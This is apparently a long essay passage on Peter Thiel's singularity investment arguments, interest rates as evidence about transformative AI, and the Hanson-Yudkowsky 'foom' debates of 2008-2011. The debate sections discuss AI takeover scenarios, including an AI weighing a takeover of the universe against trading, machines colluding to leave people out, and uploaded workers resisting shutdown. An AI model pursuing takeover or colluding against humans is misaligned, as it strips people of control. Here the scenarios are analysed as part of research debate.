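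The Singularity Institute kept the price of the second Summit low. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) offered members of the SL4 list two days of talks and two lunches for $50. Emerson wrote that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars. Thiel hosted the Summit and gave a party at his house for about 100 people the night before.

A weekend ticket to the 2009 summit in New York cost $498. *Machine Intelligence*, a Forbes article (Myers, 2009), reported more than 800 attendees. At full price, their tickets would have cost about $400,000 in total. Thiel had by then given the Institute more than $100,000. Over lunch, Myers met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they considered the singularity vital to their long-term investments. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not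 attended, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity.

Investors were a minority on the programme, where most talks dealt with brains, computers and ageing. The 2009 Summit included a panel of venture capitalists. In *Singularity Summit 2009*, the blogger Razib Khan compared it to watching the business channel CNBC, and wrote that someone then told him the moderator, "a bizarre shouter", worked there. Khan thought that most of the audience were technical people but not specialists. When one speaker predicted human-level machines in about ten years and asked for a show of hands, most of the audience disagreed.

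Khan went mainly to socialise, and judging by the crowd in the coffee room, so did many others. Some contacts proved valuable. Demis Hassabis spoke in 2010, and his company DeepMind got some of its first money from Thiel.

### Betting on the good outcome

Thiel began his 2007 talk by saying that most forecasters expect something close to the average and greatly underestimate the chance of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. According to a press report, *Peter Thiel Explains How to Invest in the Singularity*, he expected the singularity either to bring the biggest boom ever or to "blow up the whole world". In an interview at the Summit, Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, he defined the singularity as change so fast that nobody can extrapolate from the past, and said that computers, biotechnology or nanotechnology might cause it.

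Thiel then argued that no investment pays off in a catastrophe, so even an investor who correctly predicted the end of the world would make no money from it. Gold coins buried in a remote place would buy nothing afterward, and a robot might take them. He concluded that investors had no choice but to bet on success, and that the best investments would be the most aggressive ones. In a video of the talk quoted in Axios' *How to invest in the singularity*, he added that a single company or team would presumably end up worth more than everything else combined.

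Thiel also claimed that investors had been betting on the singularity, or on something connected with it such as globalisation, for about 30 years. Standard theory implied that markets should become calmer as information became cheap and plentiful, yet booms and busts had grown larger. In the 1980s Japan seemed to lead the world in technology and was promoting a "fifth generation" of intelligent computers. Its share prices soared and then collapsed. Thiel counted the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which failed in 1998, and the internet companies as further wrong bets of this kind. He thought that most of the new booms would probably be fake too, but that one would be real unless the world ended first.

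A year later Thiel developed the idea in an essay, *The Optimistic Thought Experiment* (Hoover Institution, 2008). In it, the good outcome is successful globalisation and the bad one is a world war fought with modern weapons. He treated the booms of the previous 25 years as parts of a single Great Boom, which was either not a bubble or the last and largest bubble in history. He suggested that the peak of the internet boom might have been a moment of clarity, when people saw that the old economy was doomed and that the internet was the only way out.

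Booms that can count as bets on thinking machines one year and on world trade the next are poor evidence for either. Long-Term Capital Management is an especially poor example, since it made its money from small price differences between similar bonds. The figure for Japan's share of the world's stock market value in 1989 also changed, from more than half in the talk to almost half in the essay.

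The essay also contains a good argument against Thiel's advice, that investors can be right about the future and still lose their money. In 1720 the French bought shares in a company with rights to Louisiana. Thiel reckoned that the territory was worth more than all of France by 2007, but the speculators got almost none of that value. Google, the largest of the new internet businesses when he wrote, had attracted little attention in early 2000. He therefore warned readers to distinguish China from "China", his term for the shares that insiders were willing to sell to foreigners. He added that if a country really will grow for 20 years, an investor who waits one year still gets most of the gain.

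Thiel thought that selling insurance against global disasters was another way of making the same bet. In any world where investors survive, the insurer probably keeps much of the premium, even if it charged too little for the risk. He noted that Warren Buffett had moved much of his company's money into insurance. *Apocalypse and Bubbles*, a venture capitalist's post on AVC, later summarised the essay for other investors and told them to read all of it.

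### A singularity that comes too late

In October 2009 Thiel asked the audience in New York to raise their hands for each future that worried them. A sceptical reporter for The New Atlantis estimated that 10% feared robots killing people, 30% a biotechnology disaster, 20% a war in the Middle East with new weapons and 15% a totalitarian state. Another 30% worried that the singularity would take too long, an option that got laughter and applause but that Thiel said was perhaps the most dangerous of all.

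Lenders expect borrowers to be richer by the time they repay. He argued that the financial crisis happened because people had lent on the assumption of fast growth, which technology had not produced. He therefore called it a technology crisis instead of a housing or credit crisis.

Slow growth can turn safe debts into dangerous ones. Suppose a country owes as much as it earns in a year, pays 4% interest and borrows to cover that interest. If its income also grows by 4% a year, the debt stays at 100% of income. If income grows by only 1%, the debt reaches about 180% of income after 20 years, even though the country has borrowed only to pay interest.

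This mechanism is sound, but it doesn't explain why the crisis came when it did. Thiel's main evidence for slow progress was that American real wages had not risen since 1973. If that is right, lenders had 35 years to notice the stagnation before the crisis. In the 2008 essay he had explained the housing boom differently, as a desperate gamble by tens of millions of people who were close to retirement and had saved too little.

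A reader of The New Atlantis also disputed Thiel's facts, writing that pay had risen dramatically since 1973 if health insurance and other benefits were counted. Thiel had said Americans worked many more hours than they used to, but the reader gave figures showing that average hours fell from 1,888 a year in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008. Thiel's other evidence was harder to measure. According to Khan, he told the audience to look at the science fiction of the 1950s and notice how little the world had changed since then.

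The reporter asked what would happen when growth reached its limits. Thiel answered that there might be another collapse like the recent one, and that people would have to deal with it then. The reporter later wished he had asked why speeding up innovation was so important if a collapse was coming anyway. One reader answered that a more advanced civilisation could deflect a meteor or stop a pandemic, which is a good reason for faster progress but is unrelated to debt.

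Thiel's market forecasts also changed quickly. In 2007 he expected a series of booms and busts over the next ten or twenty years. In 2009 he predicted no more bubbles for twenty years, because people had become too wary of them. Khan (2010), in *Peter Thiel thinks we're in irrational exuberance, crazy edition*, noted that by January 2010 Thiel was telling Wired that a bubble was already under way. Wired's interviewer pointed out that shares had risen strongly and that Clarium had "bet the wrong way". Thiel did far better with his $500,000 investment in one new company, Facebook, which according to Axios had made him roughly $1 billion by the time he cashed out in 2012.

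By 2011 stagnation was Peter Thiel's main subject. In August he said that there had been "insane progress" in computers and the internet but that technology as a whole had "stalled out" (McCullagh, 2011, *Peter Thiel thinks tech innovation has 'stalled'*). At that year's Summit he gave a talk called *Back to the future*. The economist Tyler Cowen also spoke there, on what he called the Great Stagnation, and debated it with Michael Vassar, by then the Singularity Institute's president.

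Some of Thiel's evidence came from lists of the very rich. According to *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?*, a collection of his arguments, he counted 92 people worth at least $10 billion in 2012. Eleven had made their money in technology, all of them in computers, and 25 in mining natural resources. Thiel considered the mining fortunes a sign of failure, because owners of resources get rich when nobody invents a way to need less of them. But a list of fortunes shows who kept the gains from an invention, which can be very different from how much the invention was worth, as with the French speculators of 1720.

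Stagnation is a serious problem for Kurzweil's view that progress in general was speeding up. It matters less for Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which requires progress only in computing, the one field Thiel exempted from stagnation. Thiel disagreed with the optimists mostly about whether progress would happen by itself. Biostasis' *Peter Thiel* quotes his remark to Wired that, after horses, cars, planes, rockets and computers, continued acceleration was "not automatic".

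Peter Thiel gave money to the Singularity Institute. In 2007 he told Reason that he supported it because its work might take 20 to 40 years to produce results, too long for a company, and was too unconventional for governments and universities. He dismissed Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research for much the same reason Kurzweil gave, and said the best course was to "hit the accelerator really hard". Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014) describes a later programme in which his foundation gave money to 19 unusual start-ups in two years, partly to draw attention to stagnation.

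In March 2015 he reused the title of his 2011 talk for a lecture at Harvard. According to the abstract in Harvard Kennedy School's *Back to the Future* (2015), he thought people had short-term worries about smartphones and long-term nightmares about AI but were neglecting the question of whether the next twenty years would bring enough new technology to sustain society. By February 2024 his interests had moved towards religion and politics. In his interview with Cowen on Conversations with Tyler (2024), he discussed an existential risk he thought people were overlooking, the end of the world, and why "muddling through" leads to disaster. He had been sceptical about muddling through since 2007, when he saw almost no possibility of an ordinary future between the boom and the catastrophe.

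### Should an investor bet everything on the boom?

The main problem with Thiel's advice is that it leaves out the ordinary future between boom and ruin. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance of a boom, an 80% chance of an ordinary future and a 10% chance of ruin. A risky asset multiplies the investor's money by 20 in the boom, halves it in the ordinary future and is worthless after ruin. A safe asset keeps its value in the first two cases and is also worthless after ruin.

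On average, each dollar in the risky asset becomes 0.1 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.5 = $2.40, and each dollar in the safe one becomes $0.90. By that measure Thiel is right, and the investor should put everything into the risky asset.

Losing half their savings would hurt most people more than gaining the same amount would help them. Economists often describe this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that halving a person's wealth hurts them as much as doubling it would help, however rich they are. Hanson's 1998 investment model used the same assumption.

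Both assets are worthless after ruin, so the investor can ignore that case. That leaves a one-in-nine chance of a boom and an eight-in-nine chance of an ordinary future. If the investor puts everything into the risky asset, a boom multiplies the money by 20, which is 4.3 doublings, and an ordinary future halves it. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes come to 0.48 doublings and 0.89 halvings, an average loss of 0.41 halvings. That is as bad as losing a quarter of the money for certain. This investor does best by putting about 17.5% into the risky asset and the rest into the safe one.

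| Portfolio | Boom | Ordinary future | Ruin | Average result | Certain result that is equally good, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All risky | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.40 | 0.75 |
| 17.5% risky | 4.3 | 0.91 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.08 |

Thiel was right that the danger of ruin shouldn't affect how the investor divides the money. If ruin had a 50% chance and the boom remained one-eighth as likely as the ordinary future, the best share would still be 17.5%. He was also right that a small chance of a boom justifies some risk. In this example, it is worth holding some of the risky asset if the chance of a boom, given survival, is more than about 2.6%, but investing everything makes sense only if that chance is above 51%. Thiel gave no such figure, and he told Reason that nobody could put numbers on the probability of a singularity.

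The result also depends on what else happens in the boom. If the boom makes nearly everyone rich, extra money is less useful to them. An investor whose wealth would rise to 4.75 times its old level in the boom even without the risky asset should hold none of it. But a worker whose wages would collapse needs money most in the boom, and should hold more than 17.5%. Hanson had given workers similar advice in 1994.

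The example optimistically assumes that the investor can identify the right asset. If one company ends up worth more than everything else, someone who correctly predicts the boom but buys a different company may lose everything.

### Spending the money instead

Thiel also left out the option of spending money now instead of investing it. In his essay he imagined a share that would be worth $100 if globalisation succeeded, with a one in ten chance of success and a nine in ten chance of catastrophe. In theory the share should cost $10, he wrote, but investors might pay any price up to $100, because it would be worth $100 in every world where they survived. He thought the extreme share prices of the preceding years might be an indirect sign of how close the world was to disaster.

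Compared with cash, the share is worth about $100, because cash is useless after a catastrophe too. But compared with a good dinner today, it is worth only about $10, since nine times out of ten the investor will never spend the $100. If people believed those odds, many would choose the dinner. Borrowers would then have to promise lenders about $10 for every $1, an interest rate of 900%, and at that rate the share would cost $10. The share can cost close to $100 only if interest rates are low, which suggests that people aren't expecting a catastrophe. Interest rates are therefore a better sign of fear than high share prices.

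Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied this reasoning to AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They considered two cases, one where AI raises world growth above 30% a year and one where it kills everyone. People who expect either one have little reason to save, so real interest rates should rise in both cases. The first case follows Hanson's 1998 rule, r = p + a·g. With his numbers, 30% annual growth in consumption per person implies a return of 33%.

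In the online post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either such AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. In his 2008 essay, Thiel had listed the 0.44% yield on ten-year Japanese government bonds in 2003, then the lowest in history, among the signs of an extreme age, but he did not draw the same conclusion. By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, investors expecting either a boom or a catastrophe would have produced a high yield.

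Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They found a similar relation using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. The bond data are limited, since even the British series, the longest of the four, starts in 1985 and so covers less than two separate 20-year periods up to 2022. None of these countries had growth close to 30%, so the argument extends the relation far beyond the data.

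### How much a low interest rate can rule out

A low interest rate is also weaker evidence against small probabilities than against large ones. Suppose lenders think there is a probability q that money will become useless within h years, because everyone will be either dead or so rich that more money makes no difference. To compensate, they need to be repaid 1/(1 − q) times as much if neither happens, which adds about −ln(1 − q)/h to the yearly interest rate.

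| Chance that money becomes useless | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

If investors were nearly certain of superintelligence within 30 years, long-term interest rates would be clearly higher. A 10% chance would add only about a third of a percentage point to a 30-year rate, which is easy to miss among other influences. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect superintelligence in that period, but weak evidence that they rule it out.

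Some readers doubted that people who expect a disaster would actually spend their money. A losing card player should play as if the one card that could still win the game will turn up. People who reason this way save as if humanity will survive, much as Thiel recommended, so the fear of extinction doesn't raise interest rates.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raised a different objection, that "economic growth" covers different kinds of growth. The kind does matter. If AI only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar in the future would be worth less to them. But if it brought an expensive treatment that stopped ageing, people might save all they could to afford it, and interest rates could fall.

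Uncertainty can also lower interest rates. If AI might make some people very rich and leave others with nothing, cautious people may save more even though they expect average growth to rise.

Competition for wealth could also raise interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled a world where AI takes over work and the richest households at that moment control most of the new machine labour. Households therefore compete for wealth beforehand, and accept lower returns from productive capital to get it. If each household's share of machine labour is proportional to its wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. In the model, people who own little when the boom comes get little of it, which makes Thiel's advice more urgent for ordinary people. But under its assumptions,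 wealth of any kind secures a share, so investors don't have to pick the winning company.

### What happened when new models came out

Investors' reactions to AI news provide a more direct test. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 15 major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. If each release convinced investors that a boom or a catastrophe was closer, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. Yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds moved similarly.

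Andrews and Farboodi pointed out that bond prices can't be used to distinguish "doom" from "bliss", since owning bonds makes no difference in either. In their simple model, the average release made investors lower their estimate of the yearly probability of these extremes by 0.132 percentage points, lower their growth forecast, or do some of both. If investors' risk aversion is 2, the cut in expected growth is 0.066 points a year.

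Adding up the releases makes the first explanation hard to believe. Fifteen cuts of 0.132 percentage points total about 2 points, so investors would have had to start with at least a 2% chance of doom or bliss every year, or about 45% over 30 years. The true total is smaller because some releases were only days apart and their effects overlap. Lower expected growth is more plausible, for example if investors had hoped for more from each model than it delivered.

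The releases may also have coincided with other news. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed and investors rushed to buy government bonds. With only 15 events, a few coincidences like this could produce much of the average fall in yields. Andrews and Farboodi's significance test assumes that the release dates were effectively random. Yields also began to fall before the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi thought this might be because some outside experts had early access to the models.

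## One project or the whole economy? The Hanson and Yudkowsky debates, 2008 to 2011

In 2007 Thiel told investors that one company or team would presumably end up worth more than everything else combined. The following year Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether something similar could happen once machines can improve themselves. One small team's machine might outgrow the rest of the world, or many firms might advance together because they trade with and copy one another.

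The exchange ran from June to December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. MIRI published it in 2013 as a free e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson expected uploads first, in roughly two to six decades, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an intelligent machine directly. They disagreed most about the chance that one such machine would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

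### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson started with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that can improve one another, and it plans to spend millions on improving them. It will sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements for its own staff, until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that tools have always helped people make better tools, and that no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

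The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen the future of computing more clearly than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have saved him, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and those usually come from a large community of builders and users.

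Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed even if he had tried to run an UberTool, but explained it differently. A word processor speeds up typing but does not improve the part of the brain that comes up with good arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work was handling text, a hoped-for gain of 20% would be only 2%. His team also depended on outsiders for nearly all its technology. If a group produces only 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive gives it an overall gain of only 0.5%.

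Gains like these do not become a chain reaction. Yudkowsky's example was a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on itself. If it becomes 20% faster, it might find 20% more improvements in the same time, which would make it 24% faster than the original. Repeating the process would bring the gain to 24.8%, and never to more than 25%.

He contrasted this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 others to split, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. If the average had been 0.9994, one splitting atom would have led to about 1,700 splits in total before the reaction died out.

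The comparison shows how a tiny change can have an enormous effect, but the physicists also had plenty of warning. The radiation levelled off at higher and higher intensities as they approached the threshold, and Fermi had calculated that the pile would cross it between the 56th and 57th layers. Nobody had a similar measurement for research. Yudkowsky complained that economists didn't study where discoveries come from, but retracted the complaint when Hanson and a reader pointed him to the literature.

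Hanson didn't accept that computers had done so little for the people who build computers. He asked whether Yudkowsky believed that modern tools made office workers only 10% more productive than the tools of 1950 had, even at making better tools. He also saw no reason to call an improvement "recursive" only when it changed a mind. Yudkowsky answered that only gains people could reinvest in further progress counted, and he doubted that computer science would have been far behind without the mouse. Neither had figures, so Engelbart's failure fits both views. It is good evidence against expecting much from better office software, but weak evidence about a machine that does the thinking itself.

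### Who else gets the invention

If UberTool's rivals can copy its tools, its lead will be short. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads grow when one win makes the next more likely, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when firms need one another's products, share technical standards or learn one another's secrets.

Hanson used information leaks to explain why some leads in history were much larger than others. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any others, and humans left chimpanzees far behind, but the first farmers and the first industrial countries had much smaller leads. People could copy farming from their neighbours, but chimpanzees couldn't acquire useful human genes. Since information now spreads more easily than ever, he expected the next leads to be small too.

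Yudkowsky accepted the list, but he thought AI would be closer to the chimpanzee case. He argued that a person can't install a better method of thinking that a machine has discovered. Projects with very different designs might also be unable to use one another's improvements. And even if many AI projects traded improvements and advanced together, the machines could reach an arrangement that left people out. This last point is his best reply to the argument from leaks, because a leak helps a company with its own AI much more than it helps everyone else.

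Hanson asked why machines with an advantage would fight instead of trading. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that alone had advanced nanotechnology, and assigned a value of 10 to sharing the technology and trading, and 1,000 to taking over the universe. These values assume that the takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the AI should try only when its chance of success is above 1%. That threshold is low, but it depends on invented numbers.

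Hanson answered that people can treat any large new technology as a total war. If enough of them believe that the other side will never share or compromise, they stop sharing too, and the belief comes true. He thought loose talk about such wars made them more likely.

Yudkowsky replied by describing three kinds of technology. In the first, progress is so smooth that nobody can win outright, even if everyone keeps secrets. In the second, progress is steep enough that a leader pulls away, but only if people stop sharing. The third has cliffs, where the next discovery lets its owner take over even if everyone has shared everything until then. Expectations decide the result only in the second kind, which is where Yudkowsky put nanotechnology. He thought AI was the third kind.

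### Renting researchers

Hanson tested his view on uploads, the technology he understood best. He estimated that dozens of groups would try to build one once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. News of the first success would attract enormous investment, and he doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would start selling uploads as soon as they cost much less than a skilled worker's wage, because the revenue would be too large to pass up. He thought the leader's owners might become trillions of dollars richer and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but that nobody would take over.

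Shulman objected that the leader would have a better use for its uploads than selling them. It could set them to work on making uploads cheaper. In the post he contributed to Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange, he described this with an equation:

ds/dt = h · e(s)

Here s is the project's knowledge in years of research work, h is the amount of computer hardware it has, and e is the number of uploaded researchers that one unit of hardware can run. More knowledge makes the uploads more efficient, so e rises with s.

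The result depends on how fast e rises, which Shulman left open. Suppose the project's uploads at first add as much knowledge in a year as the project already has. The table compares three possibilities, then shows the same project with a hundred times the hardware.

| When knowledge doubles, each computer can run | First doubling | Tenth doubling | First, with 100 times the hardware | Tenth, with 100 times the hardware |
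|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as many researchers | 10 months | 19 years | 3 days | 10 weeks |
| Twice as many | 8 months | 8 months | 2.5 days | 2.5 days |
| Four times as many | 6 months | 9 hours | 2 days | 5 minutes |

Shulman wrote that a tenfold increase in hardware could set off an immediate explosion. In his equation, though, hardware affects only the speed of progress, so a project whose progress is slowing down would still slow down on a larger computer, and would do so sooner. But even in the first row, ten doublings take about seven months instead of 62 years, which could be fast enough to beat a rival that still relies on human researchers.

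Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". He said that a company that makes uploads cheaply earns profits, but anyone with money can invest in research. If the company keeps an upload for itself, it gives up the rent a customer would have paid. He added that if buying from yourself were a great advantage, firms would merge into huge conglomerates, but conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller firms.

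The flaw in this can be seen from the figures Hanson had used on the Extropians list in 2000, $500 a year for an upload and $50,000 for a human. With $50 million a year, the leader can run 100,000 uploaded researchers. If it rents uploads out at $40,000 each, a rival with the same budget gets 1,250. The leader gives up $40,000 by keeping an upload only while customers are still waiting at that price. Once it has rented out as many as it can without cutting the price, another copy for its own laboratory costs $500. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the leader gets its researchers "wholesale instead of retail". Ordinary conglomerates gain little from this because few products sell for eighty times what they cost to make.

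That advantage lasts only as long as the monopoly, which depends on leaks and on whether the leader is willing to sell. Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. But the rival would still pay the higher price until it had uploads of its own.

Shulman also thought no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to a private firm. He thought a government could copy a few loyal experts, test the copies thoroughly and use them to improve the software and control the army. Hanson said this sounded like one of several "crazy paranoid rants". He thought early uploads would have ordinary human personalities, and that copies of the same person would quarrel as twins do.

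Shulman then argued against Hanson using Hanson's own scenario, in which a company might run millions of copies of a programmer called Alice and evict them all when customers switched to a new programming language. If the Alices rebelled, the owners of capital could lose everything. If they accepted their own deaths, someone would have found a way to control uploads well enough to build an army of them.

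Hanson suggested gentler methods, such as letting retired copies live on slowly in a cheap virtual world, or making other copies of Alice the owners who turn her off. He also pointed out that many past societies had accepted starvation and vast inequality without being totalitarian. He said that repossessing a computer requires much less power than ruling the world. That is true, but reliably preventing millions of fast-thinking workers from resisting their own deaths requires much stronger methods than repossessing cars does.

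### How much one project can do alone

Yudkowsky's most extreme example adds nanotechnology. One country gets working uploads a day before anyone else, in a world where machines can already build powerful computers from raw materials. The uploads run at 10,000 times human speed, so they have more than a year to think in the first hour. If they use that time to reach 100,000 times human speed, the next hour gives them more than ten years.

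Suppliers usually limit such a lead. A firm with a brilliant new chip design still has to wait for factories, electricity and customers. Yudkowsky argued that races become less stable as a project makes more of these things itself, because nothing outside the project then limits how fast its improvements build on one another.

Hanson responded with excerpts from his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, which argued that futurists habitually imagine self-sufficient space colonies, factories and thinking machines. He thought people had this habit because they evolved in small tribes. He noted that a self-sufficient colony would be easier to build under the sea than in space, yet hardly anyone wants to build one there. He also argued that isolated groups become more capable over time, but not as capable as groups that trade with the whole world.

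Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less on this point than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that automation would probably increase gradually. He also wrote that if the first accurate uploads ran at a hundredth of human speed, they would give their owners no special advantage. Hanson conceded that if one group made the last breakthrough in modelling the brain when computers were already far cheaper than human workers, it could gain enormous wealth to use as it liked. Both therefore thought that the first group's lead would depend heavily on what computers cost when the software first worked. A takeover is more likely if hardware is already cheap, because others then have less time to catch up.

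### Which past events are similar

Hanson's low odds rested mostly on the growth modes he had studied since 1998. Farming and industry had sped up economic growth enormously without letting one small group take over, and he expected machine intelligence to be similar. But when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, he put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

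Yudkowsky thought that past cases are a good guide only while the causes behind them stay the same. He used computer design as his example, as he had in 1996. He still expected faster minds to speed up progress there, but no longer tried to say by how much. Hanson answered that every event is new in some way, and that the important choice is which features to compare. He added that thousands of economists had tested their ideas about growth for decades, while Yudkowsky had worked out his own and few others had used them.

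Those ideas concerned what Yudkowsky called optimisation, the search for good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Cats are a product of natural selection, but they don't change how it works. People invented science, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. A machine that rewrites its own program would be improving the thing that makes the improvements, and Yudkowsky thought the only comparable event was the beginning of life.

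To test this, Hanson reasoned that if changes to the process of design matter most, the biggest accelerations in history should coincide with them. But of five main events in the early fossil record, perhaps two fitted this prediction, the appearance of cells and of sex. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and it did little to increase crop production.

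Yudkowsky replied that neither fossils nor population figures measure how fast designs improve. For example, a new kind of wolf might be 20% better at hunting but need 10% more food, and there would then be fewer wolves. He also argued that changes to the process of improvement itself were rare, so most of history consisted of ordinary inventions that made other inventions possible. Farming, for instance, led to trade, and trade led to written records of debts. This is a fair defence, but it also means that history can hardly count as evidence against his theory. Hanson told him that if he couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he had better have some other data.

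Yudkowsky did have an argument about diminishing returns, the problem that had worried Good's editor in 1962. He wrote that evolution had applied roughly constant pressure to our ancestors and hadn't needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. If that is right, improving a brain did not become drastically harder on the way from apes to humans. It could still become so above the human level, and Hanson expected easy improvements to come first there, as they usually do.

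Lenat's program Eurisko was also awkward for Yudkowsky. It could change its own rules, including the rules for changing rules, and it won a championship in a war game without having played a human before. Then it stopped finding improvements. Yudkowsky thought this was because it lacked the abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson still sided with Lenat, who had moved on to Cyc, a project to give a computer a huge stock of everyday knowledge. Yudkowsky said Lenat was wasting his life on it.

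This disagreement affects who could win. If ability comes mainly from a clever design, a small team could find one and quickly pull ahead. If it comes mainly from accumulated knowledge, a newcomer with a better design still has a lot to learn, and older projects have time to copy the design. But a machine that reads and thinks thousands of times faster than people might catch up quickly, at least where the knowledge is already written down.

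### The debate at Jane Street

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at a private event held by Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended the proposition that the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs, and Hanson opposed it.

Hanson reported in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He claimed a win, but warned that people defending unusual opinions usually gain votes in such debates. Yudkowsky lost 13 votes and Hanson lost 7, so the main effect seems to have been that 20 fewer people chose a side. One reader who had heard the recording said more of the audience were undecided at the end.

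Hanson concluded that one team was quite unlikely to find a new design powerful enough to take it "from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks". That claim is much narrower than a denial of the debate's proposition. If a large company or a government, already among the leaders, came to control half of the world economy over three years, Hanson would have been right about small teams and weeks, but Yudkowsky would have won the debate.

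A reader raised the case of governments, noting that four years passed between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests. That would be a very long lead for a self-improving project. The same reader said Hanson had separately answered that governments would be too slow to recognise what was about to happen. Others doubted this, since intelligence agencies employ people to watch for such things.

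Speed was also central to Yudkowsky's case in the debate. He compared 2,500 years of ordinary human thought with eight hours of thought on a computer, a ratio of about 2.7 million to one. A listener asked whether chimpanzees running that fast would achieve anything. Another replied that chimpanzees have had the last 2,500 years to try, but they don't pass on what they learn. Hanson said during the debate that social skills were what separated people from chimpanzees, which fits his view that knowledge builds up across a whole society.

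One reader also took Hanson to accept that a single group could take over if it alone had cheap human-level machines. The dispute would then be about whether one group could get that far ahead of the others. If machines slightly below human level are already common, a group might need only one modest, secret improvement to have the first machines that can build up a culture of their own.

### Since the debate

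Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Hanson did so in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley's online guide to the debate. A 2013 post on Econlib sided with Hanson if superintelligence came at all, but expressed surprise that he found it plausible. Yudkowsky later had a similar dispute with Christiano about the speed of takeoff, the subject of *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expected the economy to speed up enormously, so a gradual takeoff in this later dispute could still be very fast by ordinary standards.

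The AI industry has so far looked more like Hanson's picture. The model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied came from five companies, in the United States, Britain and China. Yudkowsky had some reason to stress big insights, since a single design, the transformer, turned out to matter a great deal and is now the basis of most large language models. But Google researchers published it in 2017, and rival companies built on it. Because competitors now build similar systems, they can use one another's ideas more easily than Yudkowsky expected. The leading developers are also large, expensive organisations, unlike the "brain in a box in a basement" he described.

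None of this settles what would happen once machines do most of the research, the stage both men were arguing about. Human researchers publish papers and change employers, so a company that relies on them can't keep its ideas to itself for long. A company whose researchers are copies of its own software might keep them much longer. The same lead would also matter far more, because if research ran a hundred times faster inside the leading company, a one-month lead would equal more than eight years of progress at the old pace.

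## Bets, polls and how the dates have fared

By the time of the Jane Street debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing for more than a decade without either changing the other's mind. Hanson had thought of a remedy for such deadlocks in the autumn of 1988. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complained that academic institutions tend to reward people for being popular instead of right. He wanted scientists to bet on their claims, so that the odds would reflect what informed people really believed.

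### Idea futures

In *Idea Futures*, Hanson explained a scheme for betting on claims to readers of *Extropy*, who he thought would want to know whether uploading was possible and when machines would compete for their jobs. People trade coupons that pay $1 if a claim is true, such as that someone will land on Mars by 2020. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $1, one that pays if the claim is true and one that pays if it is false. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank takes no risk. If the first coupon sells for 23 cents, the price implies about a 23% chance of a landing. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects to make 17 cents on each coupon bought at that price, and buying them pushes the price up.

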